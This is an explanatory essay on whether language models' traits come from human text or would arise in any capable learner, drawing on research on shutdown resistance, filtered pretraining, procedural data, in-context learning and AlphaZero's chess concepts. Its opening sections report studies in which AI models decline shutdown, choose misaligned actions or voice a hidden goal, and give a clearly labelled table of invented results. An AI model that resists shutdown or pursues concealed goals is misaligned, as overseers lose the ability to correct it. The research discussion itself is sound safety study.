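# What AI models learn without human data, and which of their traits come from human text

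## What makes a trait inherited or convergent, and how can an experiment tell?

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network, a kind of trainable mathematical function, until it is good at continuing documents, nearly all of which come from people. Language models can translate, write software and prove theorems. At times they also flatter their users, mislead them, or carry on with a task after being told to stop. A model may have copied any one of these traits from human writing, or the trait may be one that any capable learner would have acquired. The difference matters to AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, because it affects how a bad habit could be remedied. Training on different text might remove a habit that the model learned from human writing, but it will probably not be enough if the tasks people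 give the model reward the habit.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, examined a conversation that shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trait is inherited or convergent. A person tells an AI assistant that an experiment has ended and asks it to consent to a shutdown. The assistant declines and says it enjoys living and learning. The researchers looked for the training texts behind this answer using influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if its training data contained one extra copy of a given text. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the passage that ranked highest was science fiction in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.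 For a much smaller model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages had no such theme and just happened to share words like "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

Perhaps the assistant was imitating stories, but a system that plans well could also work out, without any stories, that it should stay on because it cannot finish its task once switched off. This is the simplest case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the thesis predicts resistance to shutdown only with further assumptions about what else an agent values. Grosse and colleagues preferred imitation as the simpler account, partly because they saw no texts about complex plans among the most influential ones. They conceded that they might have missed planning,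 since a model could learn to plan from a great many texts, each with a tiny influence. They had also searched only a fraction of the training data.

Observing a behaviour more closely does not show whether it is inherited or convergent. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, sent shutdown requests to seven recent models while they were doing programming work. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks, and sometimes wrote that the task came first, though the researchers caution that stated reasons do not establish a motive. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that role-play and plain instruction-following also remained possible explanations for those results. A model imitating fictional robots may write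 the same sentence as one planning to finish its task on time. To tell them apart, experimenters have to change what the model learns from.

### Inherited and convergent traits

An inherited trait is one that a model has because human-made data contained or described it. A convergent trait is one that learners with different data or origins acquire because the task or the world rewards it.

Biologists make a similar distinction. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same bones because all three species inherited them from a common ancestor, whereas bats and insects evolved wings separately because flight is useful to both. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the forelimb example to explain how AI assistants form. In its view, a network learns to simulate many characters while it learns to continue human documents, and later training adapts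 one of them into the assistant. On this view, it would be odd for training to build a new agent from nothing when so many are already available.

A model can inherit a trait from descriptions alone. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many statements saying that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When the experimenters asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. Similarly, an essay predicting that machines will resist shutdown could have much the same effect on a model as a novel about a machine that resists shutdown.

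An arbitrary detail in a model's behaviour can suggest that the behaviour was copied from human text. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a model's private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The model therefore seems to have copied the goal from such writing, much as a shared misprint suggests that one book was copied from another. Staying switched on in order to finish a task is not arbitrary, so that behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model copied it.

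A trait can also be both inherited and convergent. People avoid death partly because being alive helps with nearly everything else they want, and they write at length about avoiding it. A model could inherit this trait from their writing even if it would have acquired it anyway.

### How a network learns, and how researchers look inside it

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce an error score. In next-token prediction, the network reads text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability *p* to every token that might come next. The error score is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually came next, so it is lowest when the network assigns high probability to what the writer wrote.

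Reinforcement learning needs no text to imitate. The system acts, a rule or a judge gives the outcome a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In self-play, a system learns a game this way by playing against copies of itself. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without human games, so whatever goal-directedness those networks have cannot derive from human characters. Developers commonly train AI assistants to predict text first and use reinforcement learning afterwards, so a trait such as resistance to shutdown has at least two possible sources.

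In-context learning is, in a sense, a third way for a model to acquire a trait. It means improving at a task from examples in the input, with the network's weights unchanged. A model can also pick up a habit from its input, so an experimenter who has removed human influence from the training data may still reintroduce it through the prompt.

Researchers also study a network's representations, the patterns of internal activity with which it encodes inputs. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept in that activity. If a probe can tell from the activity whether a sentence is grammatical, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change the internal activity and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*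 (2026) sets a demanding version of this test. Deleting the candidate features must change how the model treats ungrammatical sentences more than deleting random features would, while barely changing how it treats grammatical ones.

### Likeness that is neither inherited nor convergent

Two networks may share a trait that neither took from human data simply because they have the same architecture (the layout of their operations) or the same training method, so the shared trait alone isn't enough to call it convergent. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks with the same design on the same photographs, varying only the random starting weights. The four networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. When the researchers paired first-layer units from two networks by how closely their activity agreed, the best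 pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared reliably and others did not. Because all four networks shared the photographs, the design and the training procedure, their agreement cannot show which of these produced the common features.

Later work has compared more varied models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings of similar representations across architectures and tasks, and even between image models and text models. This is better evidence of convergence, although people still chose the images and wrote the text.

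A designer can also cause an AI's resemblance to humans. If a game awards a point for every turn an agent survives, an agent that learns to stay alive has learned what the programmer rewarded, which is little evidence of what other tasks would reward. Tests can have the same fault. Uuk and colleagues observe that one prominent set of shutdown scenarios made a harmful action the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the scenarios may have elicited problem-solving more than self-preservation.

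The measure used to compare networks can itself make them look similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some common similarity measures give wide networks a positive score even when their representations are independent. After correction for this, the apparent trend towards global agreement disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours of which.

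### How much human influence is left in the data

No training data is entirely free of human influence, but the amount varies. Procedural data, which a simple program or random process produces with no human content, has the least. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens generated by small random programs, with a new program for each sequence. The model had no training on real language, yet with its weights frozen it could predict Wikipedia text in six languages, and its predictions improved as it was given more of the text. Even this data had some human influence, because the researchers chose the program generator's settings by how well the resulting model transferred to natural language.

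Games and simulators come next. They can exclude any record of how people behave, but people wrote the rules and decided what counts as winning. An agent that learns to value its king in chess has learned something about a game that humans invented. Physical conditions determine the values in sensor data, such as temperature readings or telescope output, and people influence the data mostly by choosing what to measure and where. Photographs and video reflect more human influence, because people point cameras at what interests them, keep the good shots, and often record human behavior.

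AI-written text belongs near human text in the ordering, because the models that write it learned from people. Its content is a poor guide to the traits it transmits. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) describes how one language model can acquire another's traits from data with no related meaning. For example, a preference for certain animals can pass through sequences of numbers that don't mention animals. Human text comes last because it contains examples of human conduct and reasoning, and many human opinions about how machines will behave.

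The ordering is rough. A video archive of people at work may contain more human behaviour than a page of AI-written arithmetic, and a bargaining simulator may reflect more of its designer's ideas about people than a game of Go does. The ordering also leaves out human judgements. When people score a system's actions, the scores are human-generated data, even if they involve little text.

### Three designs and what each can prove

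The most direct experiment is to remove the human data and see whether the trait survives. The random-program model of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich is an example. Given 8,192 examples in its input, it picked the larger of two three-digit numerals 97% of the time when one was half the other, but 68% of the time when they differed by only a fifteenth. People also find close numbers harder to compare. If an ordinary language model had shown this pattern, it would have been easy to attribute it to imitation.

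A positive result of this kind shows that human text is not necessary for the trait, but text may still contribute to the trait in language models. For example, an agent trained in a game may protect itself with no stories to copy, while a language model may protect itself because of stories in its training data.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because the system may have been too weak to show the trait. An agent that cannot foresee the effect of an off-switch will not guard it, whatever its reward. Experimenters can partly address this by testing for the abilities the trait requires. If the agent reliably protects a key that it will need ten moves later, its failure to guard the off-switch is better evidence that it lacks the trait.

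Another design compares learners of independent origin. If two systems differ in data, architecture and training method but still share a trait, the cause must be something they have in common, and the task or the world is a good candidate. The more else they share, the weaker this inference is. Two language models from rival companies make a poor pair because both were trained on much of the same internet text. Systems can also seem more different than they are. Li and colleagues found that where single units in two networks failed to match, small groups of units could still represent the same information, so a search for one-to-one matches would have missed some of the similarity.

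The best way to find the origin of a trait in language models is to vary the amount of one kind of human data and hold everything else fixed. Linguists have used this method for some time. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls its version filtered corpus training and compares "otherwise identical learners", one of which has read, for example, no sentences whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied the method to behavior. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed only in its content about AI. They then offered each model pairs of actions, one acceptable and one misaligned (contrary to what its developers would want). On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered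 text chose it 31% of the time. Adding AI-written documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate to 9%. Since nothing else changed, the text about AI was a cause of the difference.

The remaining 31% is not necessarily convergent, because the filter may have missed human text that teaches the same trait. It removed discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human beings such as Hal, but it was not built to catch a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, which ranked second in the list that Grosse and colleagues compiled. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises the same worry about filtering in linguistics. Several studies had removed a construction from the training text, found that models handled it anyway, and concluded that the models had generalised from indirect evidence. An experiment that instead inserted invented words found that models learned from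 direct evidence and failed to generalise from indirect evidence, so the filters in the earlier studies may have left some direct evidence in the text. Filtering experiments also take a lot of computation. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips for each of their four models, so experimenters can run only a few variations.

### The shutdown example with invented results

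Suppose researchers build one test in which a system can block its own off-switch, and they count how often it does. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Experiment | Invented result | Conclusion it permits | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a game agent with no human text | Blocks the switch in 60% of trials when staying on raises its score, 2% when it does not | Human text is not necessary for the behaviour | Why language models do it |
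| Train a weaker game agent, also with no human text | 0%, and it fails a simple planning test | None | Everything |
| Train a game agent that passes the planning test | 0% | Reward did not produce the behaviour in this game | Other games, longer training |
| Compare a text-trained model with a game agent of different design | Both near 40%, and near 0% when staying on brings no benefit | The task is a likely common cause | Whether both tests built in the same incentive |
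| Train language models on no, ordinary and doubled amounts of text about machines | 10%, 30%, 50% | Such text causes part of the behaviour | The source of the remaining 10% |
| Repeat that experiment with another model design | 30%, 30%, 30% | Changing the amount of this text makes no detectable difference | Whether other human text is responsible |

Together, the 60% from the game agent and the rise from 10 to 50% in the language models would mean that the behaviour can arise without human data and that, in these language models, training on text about machines strengthens it. Someone who knew only the first result might call the trait convergent and give up on changing the training text, while someone who knew only the second might expect the trait to disappear once that text was removed.

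Rates of 10%, 30% and 50% also don't show that a third of the ordinary model's behaviour is convergent and two-thirds inherited. The 10% left after removing the stories could still come from other text, such as novels about human survival. A flat result of 30%, 30% and 30% is less informative than it looks, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. The model with ordinary data might have learned the behaviour from stories, while the model without stories arrived at it by planning.

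A causal intervention could separate these cases. Suppose the researchers find internal features that are active when the ordinary model reads about fictional machines, and that suppressing them cuts its rate of the behaviour from 30% to 5%, while suppressing random features changes nothing. Suppose also that no such features drive the behaviour in the model trained without such stories, whose rate stays at 30%. The two models would then behave alike for different reasons, and the trait would be inherited in the ordinary model even though the other model acquired it without those stories.

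## What can a model learn about language from data that contains none?

All natural language comes from people, but researchers can train a model on artificial sequences that contain no language and then test it on real text. If the model predicts the text better than an untrained model, it must have gained some useful ability from those sequences rather than from human writing.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich have taken this idea furthest by never training their random-program model, the Prior-Fitted Language Model, on text. Other groups train briefly on abstract sequences and then on text in the usual way. This lets them measure the effect in larger models, but makes it harder to tell where a given ability came from.

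### A new artificial language for every sequence

Each training sequence for the Prior-Fitted Language Model comes from its own small program, a recurrent structural causal model. This is a set of numbers that repeatedly update one another according to fixed rules. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich generate a sequence as follows:

1. Pick between 8 and 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1, and give each node two to eight randomly chosen parents.
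2. Give each node a random rule for computing its next value from its parents' values. The rule comes from one of six families, which include weighted sums, polynomials, decision trees and tiny neural networks.
3. Let most nodes update at every step, and a few only at every 2nd, 4th, 8th or even 64th step.
4. Start the nodes at random values and run the program, usually with a little noise in each update.
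5. After every step, read each of the first eight nodes as a 1 or a 0, depending on whether its value is in the upper or lower half of the range. The eight digits make one byte, which is one of 256 possible symbols.
6. Throw the program away and keep only the bytes.

Any nodes beyond the first eight stay hidden and act as memory, so the same byte can lead to different continuations at different times. The slow nodes let something early in a sequence affect bytes much later, somewhat like the way an article's subject affects its vocabulary throughout. When the researchers made every node update at every step, the statistical dependence between distant bytes fell by 18%.

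Since every sequence has a new program, the model gains little from memorising particular sequences. To predict the next byte, it has to infer from the bytes so far how the program behind them behaves. The best possible prediction is the posterior predictive, a standard formula from Bayesian statistics:

P(next | past) = ∫ P(next | past, ℓ) · P(ℓ | past) dℓ, where P(ℓ | past) ∝ π(ℓ) · P(past | ℓ)

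Here ℓ is a candidate program, π(ℓ) is the probability of drawing it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". An ideal predictor averages the candidates' predictions, weighting each candidate by how common it is and how well it explains the past bytes.

Suppose there were only two programs, equally common. One starts with A or B at random and then strictly alternates, while the other tosses a fair coin for every letter. The alternating program produces ABABA with probability 1/2 and the coin-tossing program with probability 1/32, so after that prefix their weights are 16/17 and 1/17. The ideal predictor then gives a probability of 33/34, or about 97%, that the next letter is B. Training rewards the network for getting close to the ideal predictor's answer, although the network does not carry out this calculation over all possible programs.

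### Predicting Wikipedia, numerals and π

The researchers measured prediction in bits per byte, which is the usual error score for next-token prediction with logarithms taken to base 2. A uniform guess over 256 symbols scores eight bits. On Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the model's error started at eight bits and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of input. At 2.4 bits, the model typically gives the correct byte a probability of about 19%. The scores aren't comparable across languages, because an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three, the first of which is the same for the whole script and so adds almost nothing to the error. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that these predictions are worse than those of modern language models trained on trillions of tokens.

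A fall in the number of bits the model needs per byte is not very impressive by itself, since ordinary compression programs also do better as they process more of a file. The program gzip looks for repeated strings, and PPMd predicts each byte from what followed the same few bytes earlier. The researchers compared their model with both on six other kinds of data, and it needed the fewest bits on all of them. On source code it needed 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for PPMd and 2.40 for gzip, and on recorded speech 4.18 against 4.90 and 6.35. The smallest gap was on DNA, where it needed 1.94 bits against 1.99 for a simple count of which byte follows which. The model has therefore learned more than how to count repeated strings. But the comparison leaves out Wikipedia, so it does not show how much better than PPMd the model is at ordinary prose.

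Some of the tests used numerals. Given the sequence 2, 3, 4 and so on as text, the model could produce the next number exactly by the time the numbers had three digits, as long as only the last digit changed. It could handle a carry, as in 1,239 to 1,240, only once the numbers had four digits, and a carry across several nines, as in 12,399 to 12,400, only once they had five. It could also judge whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third, though its accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the sum and the third number got closer. Its comparisons of single numbers showed the same pattern.

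The model also predicted the Rudin–Shapiro sequence almost perfectly, at 0.04 bits per symbol. Each term of that sequence follows from the binary digits of its position, but terms are uncorrelated at any distance, so counting pairs of symbols doesn't help predict it. The model did no better than chance on the binary digits of π, even after a million digits. A short program can generate π, but the preceding digits provide no usable evidence of which program it is.

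### How much the result depends on human text

The training data contained no human text, but the test input included a million bytes of English, which is about 200,000 words, or roughly two novels. The model learned everything it used about English in particular, such as spelling, common words and word order, from that input. Without it, the model would again need eight bits to encode each byte. The artificial training only made the model able to learn from the text it was given.

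Human text also influenced the design of the program generator, which Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tuned for transfer to natural language. They also showed that the generator's output can match Wikipedia on several statistics, including how unevenly it uses the 256 byte values and how slowly the dependence between bytes fades with distance. The model has therefore had some indirect contact with language, but picking the best of a thousand settings passes on at most ten bits, hardly more than one letter's worth. That might be enough to favour programs with slow nodes, but not to convey a vocabulary or a grammar.

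The experiment supports the conclusion that a network can acquire the ability to learn a language from exposure before it has trained on any language, but it doesn't show that knowledge of English is convergent.

### Abstract data as a warm-up for text

In most other experiments, a model trains briefly on abstract data and then on ordinary text, and researchers compare it with an identical model that skipped the abstract data. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) did this with recurrent networks, an older design that processes one token at a time. They trained each network on one kind of sequence, froze it, and then adjusted only its word embeddings (the list of numbers that stands for each word) on Spanish text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word. Perplexity on Spanish was 493 after training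 on random words with Spanish frequencies, 256 after piano music, 171 after nested brackets and 139 after Java code.

People wrote the music and the code, but a program generated the brackets, choosing at random, with weighted odds, whether to open or close a pair. The researchers gave the bracket symbols the same frequencies as Spanish words, so the data still reflected Spanish in that respect. Brackets whose pairs could cross, as in ( [ ) ], worked just as well as nested ones, which suggests that the networks benefited from learning to link distant symbols. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) found that crossing links prepared transformers, the newer design behind most language models, better than the other structures they tried.

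Music is a less clean test, because a composer might put something language-like into it. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (Nomura, 2026) trained very small transformers on piano performances, then poetry, then prose, which lowered perplexity by 17.5% compared with training on prose alone. Music from a simple rule-based generator could help as much as real music, but about three times as much was needed. So the composers' contribution was useful but not essential, at least in models with up to about 400,000 parameters.

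Training on brackets first also helps much larger models. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets before training it on web text. It reached the same error score as a model trained only on web text while using a third fewer tokens in total, so each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. In smaller models, bracket training also improved grammar, measured over many pairs of sentences by whether the model gave the grammatical one ("Only Bill would ever complain") a higher probability than the ungrammatical one ("Even Bill would ever complain"). An equal amount of extra web text did not produce this improvement.

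*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) used a richer source. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the state of its neighbours. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random, frozen weights set a new rule for every sequence. The researchers kept only sequences that gzip could not shrink to half their size, which removed the most repetitive ones. They cut each grid into two-by-two patches, treated each patch as a token, and trained the model to predict the next one. Like the Prior-Fitted Language Model, it had to infer a hidden rule from the input.

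After 164 million of these tokens, the models trained on web text, mathematics or code. The comparison models had either no warm-up or one of the same number of tokens and amount of computation, on brackets or on one of two collections of web text. For models of 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, warming up on automata lowered final perplexity by 4 to 6% compared with no warm-up, and the models reached the final score of those without a warm-up 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Warming up on automata also worked better than warming up on ten times as much educational web text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model starting on text spends its early training on shallow local patterns, whereas a model starting on automata has nothing to learn except the rule. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

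The gains on reasoning tests were mostly small. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and there was no statistically significant gain on programming problems. The gain was larger on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts each, though these models were weak by current standards.

Even simpler procedures can have a large effect on particular skills. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates, or tracking what is on a stack. In one test, a small model had to retrieve the value paired with a given key from a list of 30 pairs. Its accuracy was about 10% without procedural training and 98% after training on brackets. Larger models that first trained on about two million tokens of procedural data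 reached the usual error score on web text with 55% of the usual amount of text. They needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for mathematics.

### Why the structure of the data matters

Several controls count against the idea that any training at all helps by putting a network's weights into a better starting range. Hu and colleagues found that models warmed up on random strings did worse at text than models with no warm-up. Jiang and colleagues found that the benefit of procedural sequences disappeared when they shuffled the tokens within each sequence. The benefit also largely disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement.

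Local statistics are not enough either. Hu and colleagues made imitations of their bracket data that kept the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but ignored the rule for matching brackets, and all of them worked less well than the real bracket data. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, ran the same check on sequences from random recurrent networks and found that the imitations gave almost none of the benefit. Variety also mattered. Sequences from one or ten networks helped little, and the gains appeared at around a hundred networks. When the sequences came from a thousand networks and the training text contained some random noise, a warm-up of 65 million tokens reduced the text a billion-parameter model needed by up to 49%.

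A model that trains for too long on abstract data, such as brackets or reversed sequences, becomes too specialized in it. For the bracket languages that helped, Hu and colleagues found an optimal amount of training, beyond which the model got worse at text. Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, found the same pattern in a model that predicts the properties of chemicals. Their best warm-up, reversing sequences, cut the error by 4.8% on one dataset, but four of their five warm-ups made the results worse on another, which was very small.

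These experiments show that models can learn some of the same skills from text and from some abstract data, but not that language models normally get those skills from anything other than text. A model without the warm-up reaches the same error score if it has more text, so it presumably learns something equivalent from the text. It is also unclear how much of the warm-up's advantage would remain in the largest models. In the automaton experiments, it persisted through 98 billion tokens of text, but leading developers train on trillions.

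### Attention layers and feed-forward layers

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, so the form of a verb can depend on a subject ten words earlier. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and many researchers think language models store much of their factual knowledge there. If general skills were in the attention layers and content in the feed-forward layers, researchers could tell something about an ability's origin from its location.

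To find which layers carry the benefit of the warm-up, researchers reset some of them to random values afterwards and measure how much of the benefit remains. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers reduced the benefit most, for both web text and code. Keeping the feed-forward and normalisation layers hurt performance on web text, perhaps because what they had learned suited only the automata. Friedemann and colleagues found a similar result for several of their chemistry warm-ups.

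Jiang and colleagues got a different answer. Keeping the attention layers helped more for pure Java code, but for natural language it was better to keep only the feed-forward layers. A model that kept only the feed-forward layers needed 42% of the usual web text, compared with 55% for one that kept everything. The two groups used different abstract data, and Jiang and colleagues worked mostly with smaller models and much shorter sequences. Either difference might explain the conflict.

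Feed-forward layers trained on sorting and removing duplicates cannot contain facts about the world, yet they helped with English. Such layers must therefore do some general processing as well as store facts, so where an ability is located in the network is a poor guide to whether the model got it from people.

The attention and feed-forward layers do hold separable skills, however. Jiang and colleagues combined the attention layers of a model trained to remove duplicates with the feed-forward layers of a model trained on a cellular automaton. After further training on four retrieval, addition and sorting tasks, the hybrid averaged 89%, compared with 57% for a model without the initial training.

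A causal intervention also provides direct evidence that models reuse what they learned from abstract data. Hu and colleagues identified the half of a model's attention heads (units within an attention layer) that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole model on text and disabled the other half. The model predicted text and judged grammar better with only the bracket heads than with a random half of the heads.

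### What produces in-context learning

The Prior-Fitted Language Model depends entirely on in-context learning, and training on automata seems to encourage it too. Lee and colleagues counted attention heads that match the current token with an earlier occurrence of it, which helps a model continue repeated sequences. Networks trained on automata had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained networks. But in both experiments the researchers gave every sequence its own hidden rule, so training directly rewarded learning from the input. Language models trained on ordinary documents acquire the ability even though nobody arranged those documents to teach it.

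Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the statistics of the training data. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, to predict the label of a final character. During most of the training, each character kept the same label, so the model could either memorise the label or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label. The test used characters that were new to the model, with labels reassigned in each sequence, so memorised labels were useless.

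Several properties of the training data made the models better at this test:

- **Burstiness.** The same character appeared several times within a sequence, as a name does within a news article.
- **Many rare classes.** With 1,600 kinds of character instead of 100, each was too rare to memorise quickly.
- **Changing meanings.** A character could have different labels in different sequences but kept one label within a sequence.

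All of these make the earlier part of the sequence more useful than memory. At first, the models that learned well from context were poor at remembering fixed labels. They could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies close to those of words in many languages. Recurrent networks of the same size trained on the same data failed to learn from context, so the network's design mattered too.

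Text has all these properties, but so might other natural data. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They devised 100 rules for transforming strings of eight binary digits, such as reversing the string or flipping every digit, and wrote the digits as DNA letters. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of examples in the prompt and passed 40% at 128 examples for the two larger models. Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with comparable computation, reached nearly 35% with the digits written as random numerals.

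The experiment shows that in-context learning can arise without human language and without data designed to teach it. It does not show that the DNA model is the better learner, because Evo2 trained on long runs of just four letters, which resemble the test, while Qwen3 rarely encounters such strings. Qwen3 scored only 12.5% on copying a string unchanged, although it copies strings easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks.

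In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six kinds of data. As a control, they shuffled the answers among the examples. A model that relied only on how common each answer was would score about the same with or without the shuffling, so the difference between the scores measures how much a model learned from the correct pairings.

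| Training data | Examples given | Accuracy, correct pairs | Accuracy, shuffled pairs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer sequences | 64 | 48.1% | 16.7% | 31.4 |
| Images | 31 | 43.5% | 18.3% | 25.2 |
| Time series | 48 | 32.6% | 14.0% | 18.5 |
| DNA | 64 | 33.2% | 15.2% | 18.0 |
| Text | 64 | 30.0% | 16.1% | 13.9 |
| Proteins | 48 | 26.4% | 16.5% | 9.9 |

The sizes of the differences are not a fair way to rank the models, because each format suits some models better than others. But the same tasks tended to benefit in every kind of data except images, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.89. The highest correlation was between DNA and proteins, which is not surprising since DNA encodes proteins. Some of the other sources also depend on people. For instance, mathematicians compiled the integer sequences, and many of them follow rules much like those in the test. A later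 section covers whether such models also come to represent the world in similar ways.

A model trained on chess games showed no effect, and one trained on piano music showed a difference of only about one point. People produce chess games and piano music but not DNA, so in-context learning doesn't require human-made data, and such data may not be enough to produce it. The negative results are weak evidence, though, because both models had only about 50 million parameters, and Breslow and colleagues note that posing the tasks differently might have worked.

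These findings are strong evidence that in-context learning doesn't need anything peculiar to human language. It could come from statistics that text and DNA share, such as repeated motifs, from the more general pressure to predict a great variety of sequences with a limited number of weights, or from both. The network's design may also matter. Evo2, though not a pure transformer, has attention layers, which the recurrent networks in Chan and colleagues' experiments lacked.

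### Facts, meanings, personas and goals

The abstract data contains no facts about the world, so the Prior-Fitted Language Model could use a fact about Paris only if its input contained that fact or enough evidence for it. The model would retain nothing once the input was gone. The same is true of word meanings. From 200,000 words of English, it might learn that "river" and "water" often occur together, but it has no other experience to connect either word to.

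The separation is partly deliberate in the warm-up experiments. Lee and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues discarded the token embeddings before training on text, because a patch of a grid or an item in a list doesn't correspond to any particular word. The models therefore had to learn what every word means from human writing. Hu and colleagues found a similar limit within grammar. When they kept only the bracket heads, the model lost much more of its ability to judge word forms than of its ability to judge sentence structure, so it seems to have learned word forms largely with other heads.

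The abstract data also contains no characters, conversations or accounts of anyone wanting anything, so a model cannot copy a persona from it. The training rewarded only correct prediction. The researchers did not test for goals, and their results are not evidence about whether goals would arise in a system that acts and receives rewards.

A model with no human training data could still pick up human habits from its prompt. If it can learn spelling and word order from a long enough input, it could presumably also learn how the people in that input argue, flatter or mislead.

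## Do systems that teach themselves a game arrive at human concepts?

The abstract sequences in the previous section had no players and no way to win, so concepts such as "threat" or "advantage" were no help in learning them. Board games have players and a way to win, and people have spent centuries working out which features of a chess position matter. A program can learn chess without any record of what they found, so if it comes to represent the same features, it cannot have copied them from human players.

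### How AlphaZero learns chess

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, starts with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights. The network receives a position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids that mark where each side's pawns, knights and other pieces stand, along with the preceding few positions and details such as castling rights. It produces a probability for every possible next move and a forecast of the result. A search program then uses the network to explore how the game might continue, looking hardest at the moves that seem most promising. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe a training run of a million steps that repeats this cycle:

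1. AlphaZero plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulated continuations, and it mostly plays the moves that the search visited most, with some randomness so that the games differ.
2. It records how the search divided its visits among the moves in each position, and who won in the end.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's preferences and its forecast gets closer to the actual result.
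4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the updated network takes over the playing of new games.

The search examines many continuations, so its choice is usually a little better than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict that choice, and as the network improves, so does the search. AlphaZero trains on no human games and gets no reward for playing like a person, yet it became stronger than any human player.

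### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

To look for human concepts, McGrath and colleagues treated each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, "has both bishops" returns 1 or 0. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written formulas for things like king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote 116 more, for features such as pins, forks and open files.

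The researchers then calculated these values for positions from 100,000 human games, gave the same positions to AlphaZero's network, and trained probes to predict each value from the activity in one layer. Each probe was linear, meaning that it could only take a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 numbers, and a penalty pushed it to use few of them. They repeated this for all 20 layers of the network's main body and for many versions saved during training.

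The probes recovered many of the concepts. Their predictions were measured by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, *r*² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers once training had reached 64,000 steps. For most concepts, probes did poorly until about 32,000 steps and then improved quickly, and their accuracy rose over roughly the first ten layers before levelling off. Accuracy at predicting whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move kept rising through the whole network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search. The next section covers more direct evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

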